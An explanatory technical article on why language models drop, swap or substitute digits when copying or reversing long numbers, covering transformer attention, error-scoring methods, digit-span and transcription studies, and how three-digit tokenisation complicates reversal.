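# Why language models make digit errors when copying and reversing long numbers

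## Copying, reversal and the parts of a language model involved

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a stretch of text, computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next, picks one, and repeats. Models of this kind now solve mathematical problems that few people can solve, yet they still make mistakes in a job that needs no mathematics: repeating a long number, or writing it backwards. A digit goes missing, two neighbours change places, a 7 stands where the source has a 1. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and other models copy strings of two symbols and lists of simulated measurements. Every model failed on a substantial share of them, although the strings were far shorter than the text these models accept. (The strings were hard on purpose: they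 contained many repeated stretches.)

### Two tasks with one right output

Copying and reversal are exact tasks. Each source has one right output, and everything else is wrong. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025), a study of abrupt learning in transformers, writes each task as a single sequence, with a separator between the source and the answer:

$$\text{copy:}\quad x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n, \text{SEP}, x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n$$

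$$\text{reverse:}\quad x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_n, \text{SEP}, x_n, x_{n-1}, \ldots, x_1$$

Copying or reversing a number has only one right answer, while a request for a summary has many acceptable ones. For 58213964, the right copy is 58213964 and the right reversal is 46931285. Long decimals also have very little redundancy, as Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*. Grammar and meaning narrow down the next word of a sentence, so a slip tends to stand out, but in a string of random digits the surrounding digits don't help correct an error.

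Both tasks have long been used to compare model designs. Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) note in *Tasklets* that the literature has several names for reversal ("reverse", "palindrome", "sequence reversal"). Their benchmark uses sources of 128 symbols and scores only what comes after the separator. Each symbol in it is a separate unit, but digits in a commercial model often are not, and this difference matters a lot for reversal. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) distinguishes reversing a string unit by unit from reversing the order of its words while keeping each word intact. Reversing a number is ambiguous in the same way. If 58213964 enters the model as the chunks 582, 139 and 64, then reversing the order of the chunks gives 64139582, while the user wanted 46931285.

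*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model that has learned "A is B" in training does not learn "B is A". Digit reversal is a different problem because the whole number is in the prompt.

### From tokens to the next digit

Almost all current language models are transformers, and the parts below are common to them.

A language model reads and writes text in units called *tokens*. In most current models, a number token is a single digit or a chunk of up to three digits, depending on the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The model looks up each token in a table learned in training and replaces it with a *vector*, a list of numbers. The vector for "7" is an entry in this table, like the vector for "the", and does not hold the quantity seven in any obvious form.

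The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention module and an MLP block.

*Attention* carries information from one token position to another, and nothing else in a standard transformer does. A digit in the source can therefore reach the output only by this route. An attention module consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which yields a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update position $t$, the head compares the query there with the key at every position $i$ up to and including $t$, and uses the results to weight the values:

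$$a_{ti} = \operatorname{softmax}_{i \le t}\!\left(\frac{q_t^\top k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{ti}\, v_i$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. *Softmax* exponentiates each score and divides by the sum, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Attention has no built-in rule that limits it to copying from one position. Suppose three source positions score 5, 1 and 1. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and the head's output is nearly a copy of one value. If the scores are 5, 4.5 and 1, the weights are about 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01, and the output is a blend of two digits.

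*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes two functions of an attention head. The queries and keys determine which position information comes from, and the values and output matrix determine what the head writes at the current position. So a head can attend to the wrong position, or attend to the right one but copy the digit inaccurately.

The *MLP block* (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on one position at a time. In its classical form it computes

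$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $h$ is the vector at that position, $W_1$, $W_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative entries to zero. An MLP block cannot fetch a digit from the source. It can only rework what attention has already brought to its position.

Neither module replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its result to it, and researchers call the running vector at each position the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer $\ell$ as

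$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \operatorname{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \operatorname{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors along the way. Unrolled over all layers, the final vector is the original token vector plus everything that every module has added. This has a consequence for digit errors. A later layer has no delete key: to get rid of a digit that an earlier layer has put into the stream, it must add something that cancels or outweighs it.

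The comparison of query and key, as written above, depends on what the two vectors contain and not on where they stand. In 58213964 that does no great harm, since all the digits differ. In a number with four 3s the model needs some way to distinguish them. A *positional encoding* supplies it. The usual one, RoPE, takes the entries of each query and key in pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position $t$. If the angle for the $j$-th pair is $\varphi = t\beta_j$, the pair $(u, v)$ becomes

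$$(u\cos\varphi - v\sin\varphi,\;\; u\sin\varphi + v\cos\varphi)$$

The frequency $\beta_j$ differs from pair to pair. Write $R_j(t)$ for this rotation. When the model multiplies a query rotated for position $t$ with a key rotated for position $i$, the two rotations combine into one by $i - t$:

$$(R_j(t)\,q)^\top (R_j(i)\,k) = q^\top R_j(i-t)\,k$$

Only the distance between the tokens remains. That suits a rule such as "fetch the token five places back" but suits copying less well, because the distance from an output digit to its source depends on the number's length, as Wen and colleagues point out. In reversal, the distance changes with every digit.

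After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score, or *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the correct digit is "1", with a logit of 12, and "7" has a logit of 10. Then "1" is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as "7". A program that always picks the most likely token will write "1", but one that samples tokens according to their probabilities (a common setting) will write "7" roughly one time in eight.

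The chosen token joins the text, and the model runs again on the longer text to produce the next one. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product, which *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) writes in full for the reproduction of memorised text. For an answer $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$ it is

$$P(y_1, \ldots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

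Long outputs are therefore hard to get exactly right. To get a 50-token answer entirely right nine times in ten, a model needs a probability of about 0.998 for the right token at each step. In the formula, each new token also depends on those already written, including wrong ones. A model that answers directly cannot go back and correct a digit. Haque and colleagues note that even a program that always takes the top token can drift after an early mistake.

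### Kinds of error and how to score them

A digit-level error is a wrong, missing, extra or swapped digit in an output that otherwise has the right form. Here is one of each for a copy of 58213964.

| Error | Output | Right place, counting from the left | Right place, counting from the right | Single-digit edits to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 58273964 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 1 |
| Transposition | 58231964 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 |
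| Omission | 5821964 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 |
| Insertion | 582133964 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 1 |

Exact-match accuracy, the share of outputs in which every digit is right, counts all four as failures. The other columns measure how bad each failure is, and their results differ. In the omission, the model dropped a single 3, which moved the 9, 6 and 4 after it one place to the left, so only 4 of the 8 digits are in the correct position. The last column gives the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. For the omission this is 1, because reinserting the 3 restores the number. A swap of neighbouring digits counts as two edits, though a variant of the measure counts it as one.

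Scores by position also depend on where the error occurs. If the model drops the first digit instead of the fifth, the output 8213964 has no digits in the right place counting from the left and 7 of 8 counting from the right. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) aligns whole numbers from the last digit, which makes sense for arithmetic because the last digit is always the units. It reports this "digit match" alongside exact match and the difference in length. In its worked example, a model writes 425.925535321 for 31415.92653582. Exact match is 0, digit match is 8 out of 13, and the lengths of the integer and decimal parts differ by 3 in total. A figure such as "60% of digits right" is hard to interpret without knowing how the digits were aligned.

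The choice of score can change which task looks harder. *Universal Transformers* (2018) reports results for models trained on strings of 40 decimal digits and tested on strings of 400. The ordinary transformer got 53% of characters right in copying and 13% in reversal, but it got only 3% of whole sequences right in copying and 6% in reversal. Those last two figures are so small that the difference between them may be noise. The paper's own design, which applies the same layer repeatedly, got 91% of characters and 35% of whole sequences right in copying. If 9% of characters had gone wrong independently of one another, practically no string of 400 would have been perfect. The errors must have been concentrated in some of the strings, as would happen if one slip displaced everything after it. These were small models built for the test, so their accuracy doesn't show how well a current system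 would do, but the gap between the two scores is still useful.

Edit distance gives a good deal of credit to a long, well-formatted wrong answer. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025), a benchmark on data structures, found that GPT-4.1 had the same Levenshtein-based score, 0.75, on two tasks, although its all-or-nothing accuracy on one was more than three times that on the other. Haque and colleagues used a stricter rule when they had models copy lists of decimals into program code. They counted a number as present only if its exact string appeared in the output, which does not distinguish a number with one wrong digit from a number the model never wrote.

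### Where an error can arise

The model has to read the digits, find the next one, and write it. It can make an error at any of these steps.

Reading a number's digits is trivial when each digit is its own token. When the model receives 139 as one token, the input doesn't show that the token contains a 1, a 3 and a 9 in that order, so the model needs to have learned this.

A transformer uses attention to locate the next digit. *Limitations of Language Models in Arithmetic and Symbolic Induction* (2022) describes number copying this way. An ordinary program would keep a counter and raise it by one after each digit, but a transformer has no such counter and must work out its position from the text at every step. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find the next digit by looking for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it.

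Finally, the model may read and locate the digit correctly, so that the right value is in the residual stream, but still write the wrong one. A later layer may add a vector that makes another digit more likely (overwriting), or the error may occur during emission, the step from an internal result to written tokens.

The finished output only hints at which of these happened. The omission 5821964 could result from attention slipping one place ahead or from a chunk being read as two digits instead of three. The substitution 58273964 is less likely to be a location error alone, since 58213964 contains no 7 that attention could have copied by mistake. Researchers have to examine the internal vectors, with tools such as probes and lenses, to learn more. Haque and colleagues scored only finished code, so their results don't show whether the right digit was ever available inside the model. Wen and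 colleagues examined a small transformer that they had trained to copy strings of two symbols, and found that its last attention layer put weight on wrong tokens near the right one, which is evidence of errors in locating. Evidence that later layers replace right values comes mostly from counting and arithmetic, where the model has to compute its answer. The same mechanism may not operate in copying and reversal, where the answer's digits are already in the prompt.

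## How often digits go wrong, and which errors occur

### Digit spans, forwards and backwards

Psychologists measure short-term memory with the *digit span* test. A person sees or hears a list of digits and repeats it, in the same order or in reverse, and the lists get longer until the person fails. Adults average about seven digits forwards and five backwards. The test amounts to copying and reversal, so several groups have given it to language models. The scores of people and models are not strictly comparable, because a person has to answer from memory, while a model still has the digits in its prompt.

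*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports the sharpest contrast between copying and reversing. It tested six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models were given lists of random digits separated by commas, such as 5, 2, 8, 1, 9, 7. Every model copied at least 99% of the 50-digit lists perfectly. Scores for reversing lists of only 15 digits ranged from 83% for Llama 3.1 70B to zero for Qwen2 7B, and the larger model in each family did much better than the smaller one. A likely reason reversing is harder is that the distance between an output digit and its source changes from one digit to the next.

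A year earlier, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, had put the forward span of most of these models above 50 digits and the backward span between 11 and 20. The backward range is approximate because the lists had 7, 15, 20, 30 or 50 digits, and none had 11. Combining 70 lists with 30 versions of the prompt gave 2,100 trials, but if the lists were split evenly, there were only 14 at each length. Scoring was based on the digits and their order and ignored missing commas.

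Qwen2 7B scored the same on backward lists of 15, 20 and 30 digits. But the perplexity of the correct answer, which is higher when the model assigns its tokens lower probability, was higher at 30 digits.

Newer models reverse longer lists. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) ran nine models through 50 sessions each, with two lists at every length up to 20 digits. A session's score was the longest length at which the model got both lists right. All nine models scored 20 in every session when repeating the digits in order. When reversing them, Llama 3 8B averaged 9.08 and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 19.36, while GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 8B scored 20 every time. Fifty people who took the same test averaged 6.88 forwards and 5.90 backwards.

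Qwen3 8B scored 20 in that test with or without reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. De Langis and colleagues, however, found that reasoning helped the weaker models, including Qwen3 8B, with backward lists but left them well short of perfect. Across this task and a reading task, most of the errors came from reasoning that never reached an answer or that drifted into invented content. The two studies may disagree partly because De Langis and colleagues used lists that went beyond 20 digits. The answer format may also have contributed, since Wang and colleagues had the models enter the digits as separate key presses.

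In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report much lower scores. They averaged the scores of 54 open-weight models from 23 families and compared them with those of people who took the test in an earlier study.

| List | Models, entirely right | People, entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards, 9 digits | 75.0% | 32.7% |
| Backwards, 3 digits | 61.1% | 96.1% |

Over all lengths, the models' forward accuracy exceeded their backward accuracy by 41.9 percentage points, against 4.7 points for people.

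Llama 3.1 8B can repeat 50 digits, yet the average model in Hou and colleagues' panel fails on a quarter of lists of nine. Model size is probably the largest factor in this difference. The panel includes models with as few as 0.36 billion parameters, each with the same weight in the average as a model with 141 billion, whereas the smallest model that de Langis and colleagues tested has 7 billion. The prompts also differ. De Langis and colleagues gave two worked examples before the list and averaged over 30 wordings. Hou and colleagues replayed the trial sequences of three human participants, with the material still visible to the model, and took one answer per step at temperature zero (always the most likely token). They state that their scores are not estimates of capacity. Badly formatted answers explain very little of the difference, because 99.97% of the records in the whole battery were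 technically valid.

An average of 61% on three backward digits could mean that every model reverses about six lists in ten, or that six models in ten reverse nearly all of them while the rest repeat the list forwards. Repeating the list forwards is a failure to follow the instruction, so it is a poor example of a digit-level error. The human figure for nine digits may also be unrepresentative, because the original test adapted the length of the lists to each person and those who reached nine digits may have been better than average.

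### From one digit to a whole output

Suppose a model writes each digit correctly with probability $q$, and an error at one digit has no effect on the others. The probability that all $N$ digits are right is then

$$P = q^N$$

For $q = 0.99$ and $N = 50$, this gives a probability of 0.61 that the whole output is correct, so a model that gets 99 digits in 100 right would still make an error in about two outputs in five. For $q = 0.999$ and $N = 300$, the probability is 0.74.

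Inverting the formula gives $q = P^{1/N}$, which converts an exact-match score into an accuracy per digit and puts results for different lengths on one scale. Here are the backward scores of de Langis and colleagues after this conversion.

| Model | Reversed lists of 15, entirely right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 98.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 59% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 51% | 95.6% |
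| Gemma 2 9B | 21% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 70% at most |

A score of 99% when copying lists of 50 digits in order implies an accuracy of 99.98% per digit. So if the formula holds, even Llama 3.1 70B, the best of the six models at reversal, gets a digit wrong roughly sixty times as often when reversing a list as when copying it in order.

GPT-5.4 made no errors on the 20-digit lists of Wang and colleagues, with 100 lists in each direction. When $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (at 95% confidence), which is 3% here, or higher if some lists were repeated. The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that never errs from one that fails on 3% of 20-digit lists, which would fail on about 14% of 100-digit lists if errors were independent and equally likely at every digit.

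All of this assumes that $q$ is the same at every digit and that errors don't come in groups. A dropped digit violates the second assumption when scoring is by position, because it shifts every digit after it.

### Long lists of decimals

The transcription experiment by Haque and colleagues provides a check on the formula, applied to entire numbers instead of single digits. They gave 11 open-weight models lists of 100, 300 and 500 numbers. Each number was a decimal such as 56745205.12641613782888039275, which has 28 digits, so a list of 100 contains 2,800 digits. In one prompt, they asked for Python code that declares a variable for every number. In the other, they asked for code that adds the numbers up, and they forbade lists and arrays so that the model had to write out each number. The experiment comprised 6,600 runs, with about 100 for each combination of model, prompt and length.

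In 909 of 2,200 runs (41%) on the lists of 100 numbers, the output contained every number exactly. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was perfect in every run, while six of the 11 models never produced a perfect run. For the other five, the average share of numbers present can serve as an estimate of $q$, and $q^{100}$ predicts the fraction of runs that are perfect.

| Model | Numbers present, average | Perfect runs, predicted | Perfect runs, observed |
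|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100.00% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.85% | 86% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.69% | 73% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.67% | 72% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 97.38% | 7% | 94.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 departs from the prediction most. If its errors had been spread evenly, hardly any run would have been perfect. Nearly all of them were, and the few that failed contained only about half of the numbers on average. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, failed in a third of its runs, and the averages imply that a failed run was typically missing a single number. Independent errors would produce a similar pattern, but so would one difficult number that the model repeatedly got wrong. The two Llama models had almost the same average accuracy but very different rates of perfect runs, so average accuracy is a poor guide to how often a whole output is correct.

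No run was perfect on the longer lists. The share of numbers present, averaged over all models, fell from 63% for lists of 100 to 16% for 300 and 7% for 500. Haque and colleagues conclude that the accuracy per number falls with length. A constant accuracy $q$ would make perfect runs rarer as the list grows, but it would not change the average share of numbers present.

For the strongest models, part of the drop may reflect a cap on output length rather than how accurately they copy. The best run of any model contained 269 numbers on the lists of 300 and 271 on the lists of 500. GPT-OSS 120B had medians of 219 and 205. The count hardly changes when the list grows by two thirds, which looks a lot like a cap. Haque and colleagues also suspect one, but they could not prove it without the lengths of the raw outputs.

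None of the numbers appeared in 45% of runs on lists of 300 and 56.5% of runs on lists of 500, and truncation doesn't explain these runs. GPT-OSS 20B reproduced a median of 214 numbers out of 300, yet a quarter of its runs contained none. No single value of $q$ gives both results. Haque and colleagues call this failure *derailment*, in which the model writes something that resembles the requested code but without the data. Their exact-string scoring may also count other failures as derailment, since a run that rounded every decimal would score zero too.

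### Which digits go wrong

Neither the transcription scores nor the digit-span scores show which digits went wrong.

Wang and colleagues analysed wrong answers on the digit span from runs in which the prompt told the model to behave like a person with limited memory. When simply asked to do the task, their models made almost no errors on forward lists. Of the wrong answers they analysed, 87% had the right length, against 55% for people. Typically the model reproduced the whole list except for one or two digits in the middle, as when 6 7 2 6 0 8 2 7 4 9 9 became 6 7 2 6 8 8 2 7 4 9 9. Because the model was imitating human mistakes, these errors may look nothing like the ones it makes when simply asked to do the task.

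The method is still useful because Wang and colleagues also computed how often a digit was wrong when the previous digit was wrong. If errors were independent, this rate would equal the overall error rate. It was 71% for people and 56% for the models imitating them. It reached 94% when a model first had to compress the list into four short notes, because the answers often stopped early and every missing digit counted as wrong. The same calculation on ordinary copying errors would show directly how reliable $q^N$ is.

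*AI-rithmetic* (2026) sorts frontier models' wrong sums by type and finds the leftmost wrong digit in each. Many of the errors are consistent with the model adding digits from mismatched columns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B were typically off by one position, while GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 tended to be off by three. GPT-5 was also more accurate at every third number length than at the lengths in between. The shift of three positions suggests that the chunks in which a model reads a number play a part. A model could plausibly take digits from the wrong column when copying too, but the error rates for addition don't apply to copying, because addition also requires the model to line up two numbers and carry.

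Voice agents, programs that handle customer calls, can also lose digits when they speak. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 213 scenarios full of confirmation codes, dates and amounts of money. One of its scores, speech fidelity, compares the agent's audio with the text it was meant to speak. Many of these agents use a language model to write the text and a separate program to turn it into sound. If the language model writes 58213964 and the caller hears 5821964, the language model copied correctly and the speech program dropped the 3. Other agents produce speech directly, with no written text in between, so the score checks whether they correctly speak the codes and amounts that came from the caller or from a database. A missing digit in speech is therefore weak evidence about copying in text. The study does illustrate why exact scoring matters,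 because a code with one wrong character is useless to the caller but scores nearly perfectly on word error rate, the usual measure for transcripts.

Tests of the newest models mostly use letters. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, with and without reasoning, and models from the Gemini, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek series on copying strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. The strings were random, made up of long runs of one letter, or a single letter throughout. Qwen3.5 returned 112 empty answers, all on strings with runs or a single letter. The frontier model failures that Wen and colleagues report also come from highly repetitive strings. A random number contains little repetition of this kind, so these results apply more to a number like 7000000007 than to one like 58213964.

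The larger gap in the evidence concerns reversal. None of the scores above show which digit of a reversed number goes wrong, or how often the error is a swap, an omission or a substitution. De Langis and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also separated each digit from the next, whereas people usually write long numbers without separators. These studies don't measure how well GPT-5.5 or later models reverse plain numbers of 50 or 100 digits. Such a test would be easy to run, and the positions of the errors could help explain them. Errors clustered at every third digit would point to the way the tokeniser splits the number, while errors that become more common towards the end would suggest that the model tracks its position less accurately as it goes on.

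## How a number is cut into tokens, and how digits are recovered from them

Tokenisers differ in how they cut numbers, so the same eight digits can enter one model as eight tokens and another as three. A model that receives three tokens can use the individual digits only if it has learned which digits each token contains.

### How tokenisers cut numbers

Most tokenisers get their vocabulary from *byte-pair encoding* (BPE), a compression method run on a large sample of text. It starts from single characters, finds the most common pair of neighbouring tokens, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. BPE has no special rule for digits, so a string of digits gets its own token only if it was common enough in the sample. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that this left GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, with tokens for some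 three-digit strings but not others, in no clear pattern. Its tokeniser kept some four-digit numbers whole and split the rest in one of four ways: 123|4, 12|34, 1|234 or 1|23|4.

Many later models use a fixed rule instead. The simplest gives every digit its own token, so 12345678 becomes 1|2|3|4|5|6|7|8. Another has a token for every string of one, two or three digits (1,110 strings in all) and cuts a number into threes from the left, with a shorter token at the end if needed, so the same number becomes 123|456|78. The cut can also run from the right, giving 12|345|678, which matches where people place commas in large numbers. Each of these rules cuts all numbers of the same length in the same way. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) measures this consistency as the entropy of the splitting patterns, which is zero under a fixed rule and positive for a tokeniser like GPT-3's.

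| Models | Rule | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 | Threes from the left | OpenAI's published code |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | Threes from the left | Open tokeniser |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Haiku 4.5, Fable 5.1 | Threes, direction uncertain | Token counts from Anthropic |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Single digits | Token counts from Google |
| Llama 1 and 2, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 and 3, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V2 | Single digits | Open tokenisers and documentation |
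| GPT-3 | Irregular | Open tokeniser |

Anyone can run an open-weight model's tokeniser to see how it splits numbers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that Llama 3 uses one token each for 9, 10, 99 and 100, while Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi use one per digit (Mistral and Phi add one for a leading space). *IGC* (2025), which builds a calculator module into Llama 3.1 8B, confirms that this model groups digits in threes from the left. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's recent open-weight models also have a token for every number of up to three digits.

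For Claude and Gemini, outsiders can see only the token counts that the companies' APIs return. *AI-rithmetic* found that a $d$-digit number takes $d$ tokens in Gemini 2.5 and $\lceil d/3 \rceil$ tokens ($d/3$ rounded up) in Claude Opus 4.1. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) repeated the measurement in September 2026 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, adding the digits of a 40-digit number one at a time. The token count rose at the 1st, 4th, 7th digit and so on up to the 40th, from which Desyatirikov infers that the digits are grouped in threes from the left.

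However, cutting a number into threes from the right would give the same token counts at every length. An eight-digit number has three tokens whether it is cut from the left (123|456|78) or from the right (12|345|678). Desyatirikov notes that the counts can't exclude a cut that changes as the string grows, as a cut from the right does. Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions*, a study of number tokenisers, mentions a rumour that Claude cuts from the right, which the counts neither confirm nor refute.

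Developers also change the rule between versions. Llama moved from single digits to groups of three digits with its third generation, and Singh and Strouse still listed Claude 2.1 as using plain BPE. A result for one version may therefore not apply to the next.

### Copying moves whole tokens

If the source and the copy have the same format, the tokeniser cuts them in the same places. To copy 12345678, a model with three-digit tokens outputs the source's tokens, 123, 456 and 78, in their original order. This doesn't require any information about the digits inside each token, such as the 5 in 456, so the model could copy three arbitrary symbols in the same way.

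In such a model, a digit-level error is often a single wrong token. The model reads 58213964 as 582|139|64. If it makes the substitution 58273964, it has written 739 instead of 139, and if it makes the transposition 58231964, it has written 319. Even the omission 5821964 may be one wrong token, because the model can write 582, 19 and 64. All three wrong tokens share most of their digits with 139. A model that handled tokens purely as symbols would be more likely to drop 139 or replace it with another token from the source, such as 582. The kinds of errors a model makes when copying unseparated numbers could therefore show whether it copies tokens or digits, but published copying scores don't break errors down by kind.

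Copying a number into a different format requires knowledge of the digits inside each token. If 12345678 is split as 123|456|78, then to copy it as 12,345,678 the model has to write the token 345, which takes its 3 from the first source token and its 4 and 5 from the second. Putting a country code in front of a phone number has the same effect. With 44 in front of 12345678, every cut moves and the tokens become 441|234|567|8.

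### Reversal mixes digits from different tokens

The tokeniser cuts 12345678 as 123|456|78, and would cut its reverse, 87654321, as 876|543|21. To write the first token, 876, the model needs the 8 and 7 from the source token 78 and the 6 from 456. The second token, 543, needs the 5 and 4 from 456 and the 3 from 123. If the source had one more digit, each token of the reversed number would need digits from only one source token.

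| Source | Reversed | Output tokens that mix two source tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 123, 456, 7 | 765, 432, 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 123, 456, 78 | 876, 543, 21 | 2 of 3 |
| 123, 456, 789 | 987, 654, 321 | 0 of 3 |

The general rule follows from counting places. In a number of $n$ digits, place $p$ of the reversed number holds source digit $n+1-p$. The $k$-th output token covers places $3k-2$ to $3k$, so it holds the source digits

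$$n-3k+3,\quad n-3k+2,\quad n-3k+1.$$

The source is cut after digits 3, 6, 9 and so on. The three digits above lie between two neighbouring cuts only if $n-3k$ is a multiple of 3, so $n$ must also be a multiple of 3. At any other length, every full output token mixes digits from two source tokens. When a model reverses a 50-digit number, this happens in 16 of the 17 output tokens, compared with none of the 17 for a 51-digit number.

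When the length is a multiple of three, the model can reverse a number by fetching one source token at a time and looking up its reverse (456 becomes 654), which takes the equivalent of a 1,000-entry table. At other lengths, an output token can contain digits from two source tokens, which can form a million different pairs. A model is unlikely to memorize a table that large, so it has to extract individual digits from both tokens and combine them.

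To reverse a number, a model also needs to know the number's length. *IGC* points out that a digit's position counted from the left is always enough to tell which token holds it, but a position counted from the right is enough only if the length is known. *IGC* makes this point about arithmetic, but it also applies to reversal, which starts from the right.

There is one way around the mixing. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) defines a tokeniser $\tau$ as stable under reversal if, for every text $s$,

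$$\tau_T(T(s)) = \pi(\operatorname{rev}(\tau(s))).$$

Here $T$ reverses the characters, $\operatorname{rev}$ reverses the order of the tokens, $\tau_T$ is the tokeniser for reversed text, and $\pi$ is a fixed one-to-one replacement of tokens. If $\pi$ reverses the digits inside each token and both tokenisers group digits in threes from the left, the equation holds for 123456789 but fails for 12345678, where the left side is 876|543|21 and the right side is 87|654|321. Both sides still spell 87654321, and the tokens 87, 654 and 321 are all in the model's vocabulary, so it could write them in that order without combining digits from different input tokens. But in ordinary training text a two-digit token comes only at the end of a longer number, so the model has had little practice in starting a longer number with one.

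If models keep to the usual cut, reversal errors should vary with length modulo 3 (the remainder after division by three), with higher accuracy at lengths 30, 33 and 36 than at the lengths in between. This cycle should not appear in models with single-digit tokens, or when copying in the same format. The direction of the cut doesn't matter as long as it is the same for source and output. With threes cut from the right, 12|345|678 reverses to 87|654|321, where the token 654 combines digits from 678 and 345.

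Nobody appears to have published a test of this. The digit-span studies can't test it because de Langis and colleagues and Wang and colleagues separated the digits, so each token holds one digit in any model. The models that Hou and colleagues tested often failed to reverse lists of only three digits, where mixing can't occur, so those failures have some other cause.

### Reading the digits inside a token

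Several experiments indicate that the digits 4, 5 and 6 can be read from the vector for the token 456, although nothing guarantees this.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the input vectors of the number tokens from 0 to 999. On a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, the probes scored 99.9% for GPT-2 and 99.8% for Llama 3.2 1B in reading a number's last digit. Probes for the remainder after division by 7 stayed at chance. The last digit can therefore be read from the input vector before the first layer runs, but this test didn't cover the tens and hundreds digits. The same study also trained models on six-digit addition. This structure developed when a model received each number as two three-digit tokens, but not when it received most numbers as single tokens. Models may learn the digits inside a token because some tasks, such as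 carrying from one token to the next, require them.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked for all the digits at once. They arranged the ten values of a digit $t$ around a circle:

$$\operatorname{circle}(t) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\; \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

For each digit place, a separate probe maps the model's internal vector to a point in the plane, as close as possible to the right point on the circle. The angle of that point gives the digit. The probes were trained on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. From the third layer on, they got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B, which has three-digit tokens, and for 92% in Mistral 7B, which has single-digit tokens. A probe trained to read the whole value from one circle succeeded less than 1% of the time, and probes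 for most bases other than 10 succeeded no more than about 20% of the time.

An accuracy of 91% is high for a probe but would be poor for reversal. A model that read its tokens with the same accuracy would get all 17 tokens of a 51-digit number right only about one time in five. The model may be more accurate than the probe, however, because it may hold the digits in a form that such a simple probe partly misses.

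Models' mistakes are further evidence that they represent a number digit by digit. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of the wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors were in a single digit, often not the last. When the correct sum was 833, a typical wrong answer was 633 or 823. If the model handled a number as one quantity with some noise, its errors would be close in value, such as 834. The substitution of 739 for 139 follows the same pattern, although their evidence comes from addition.

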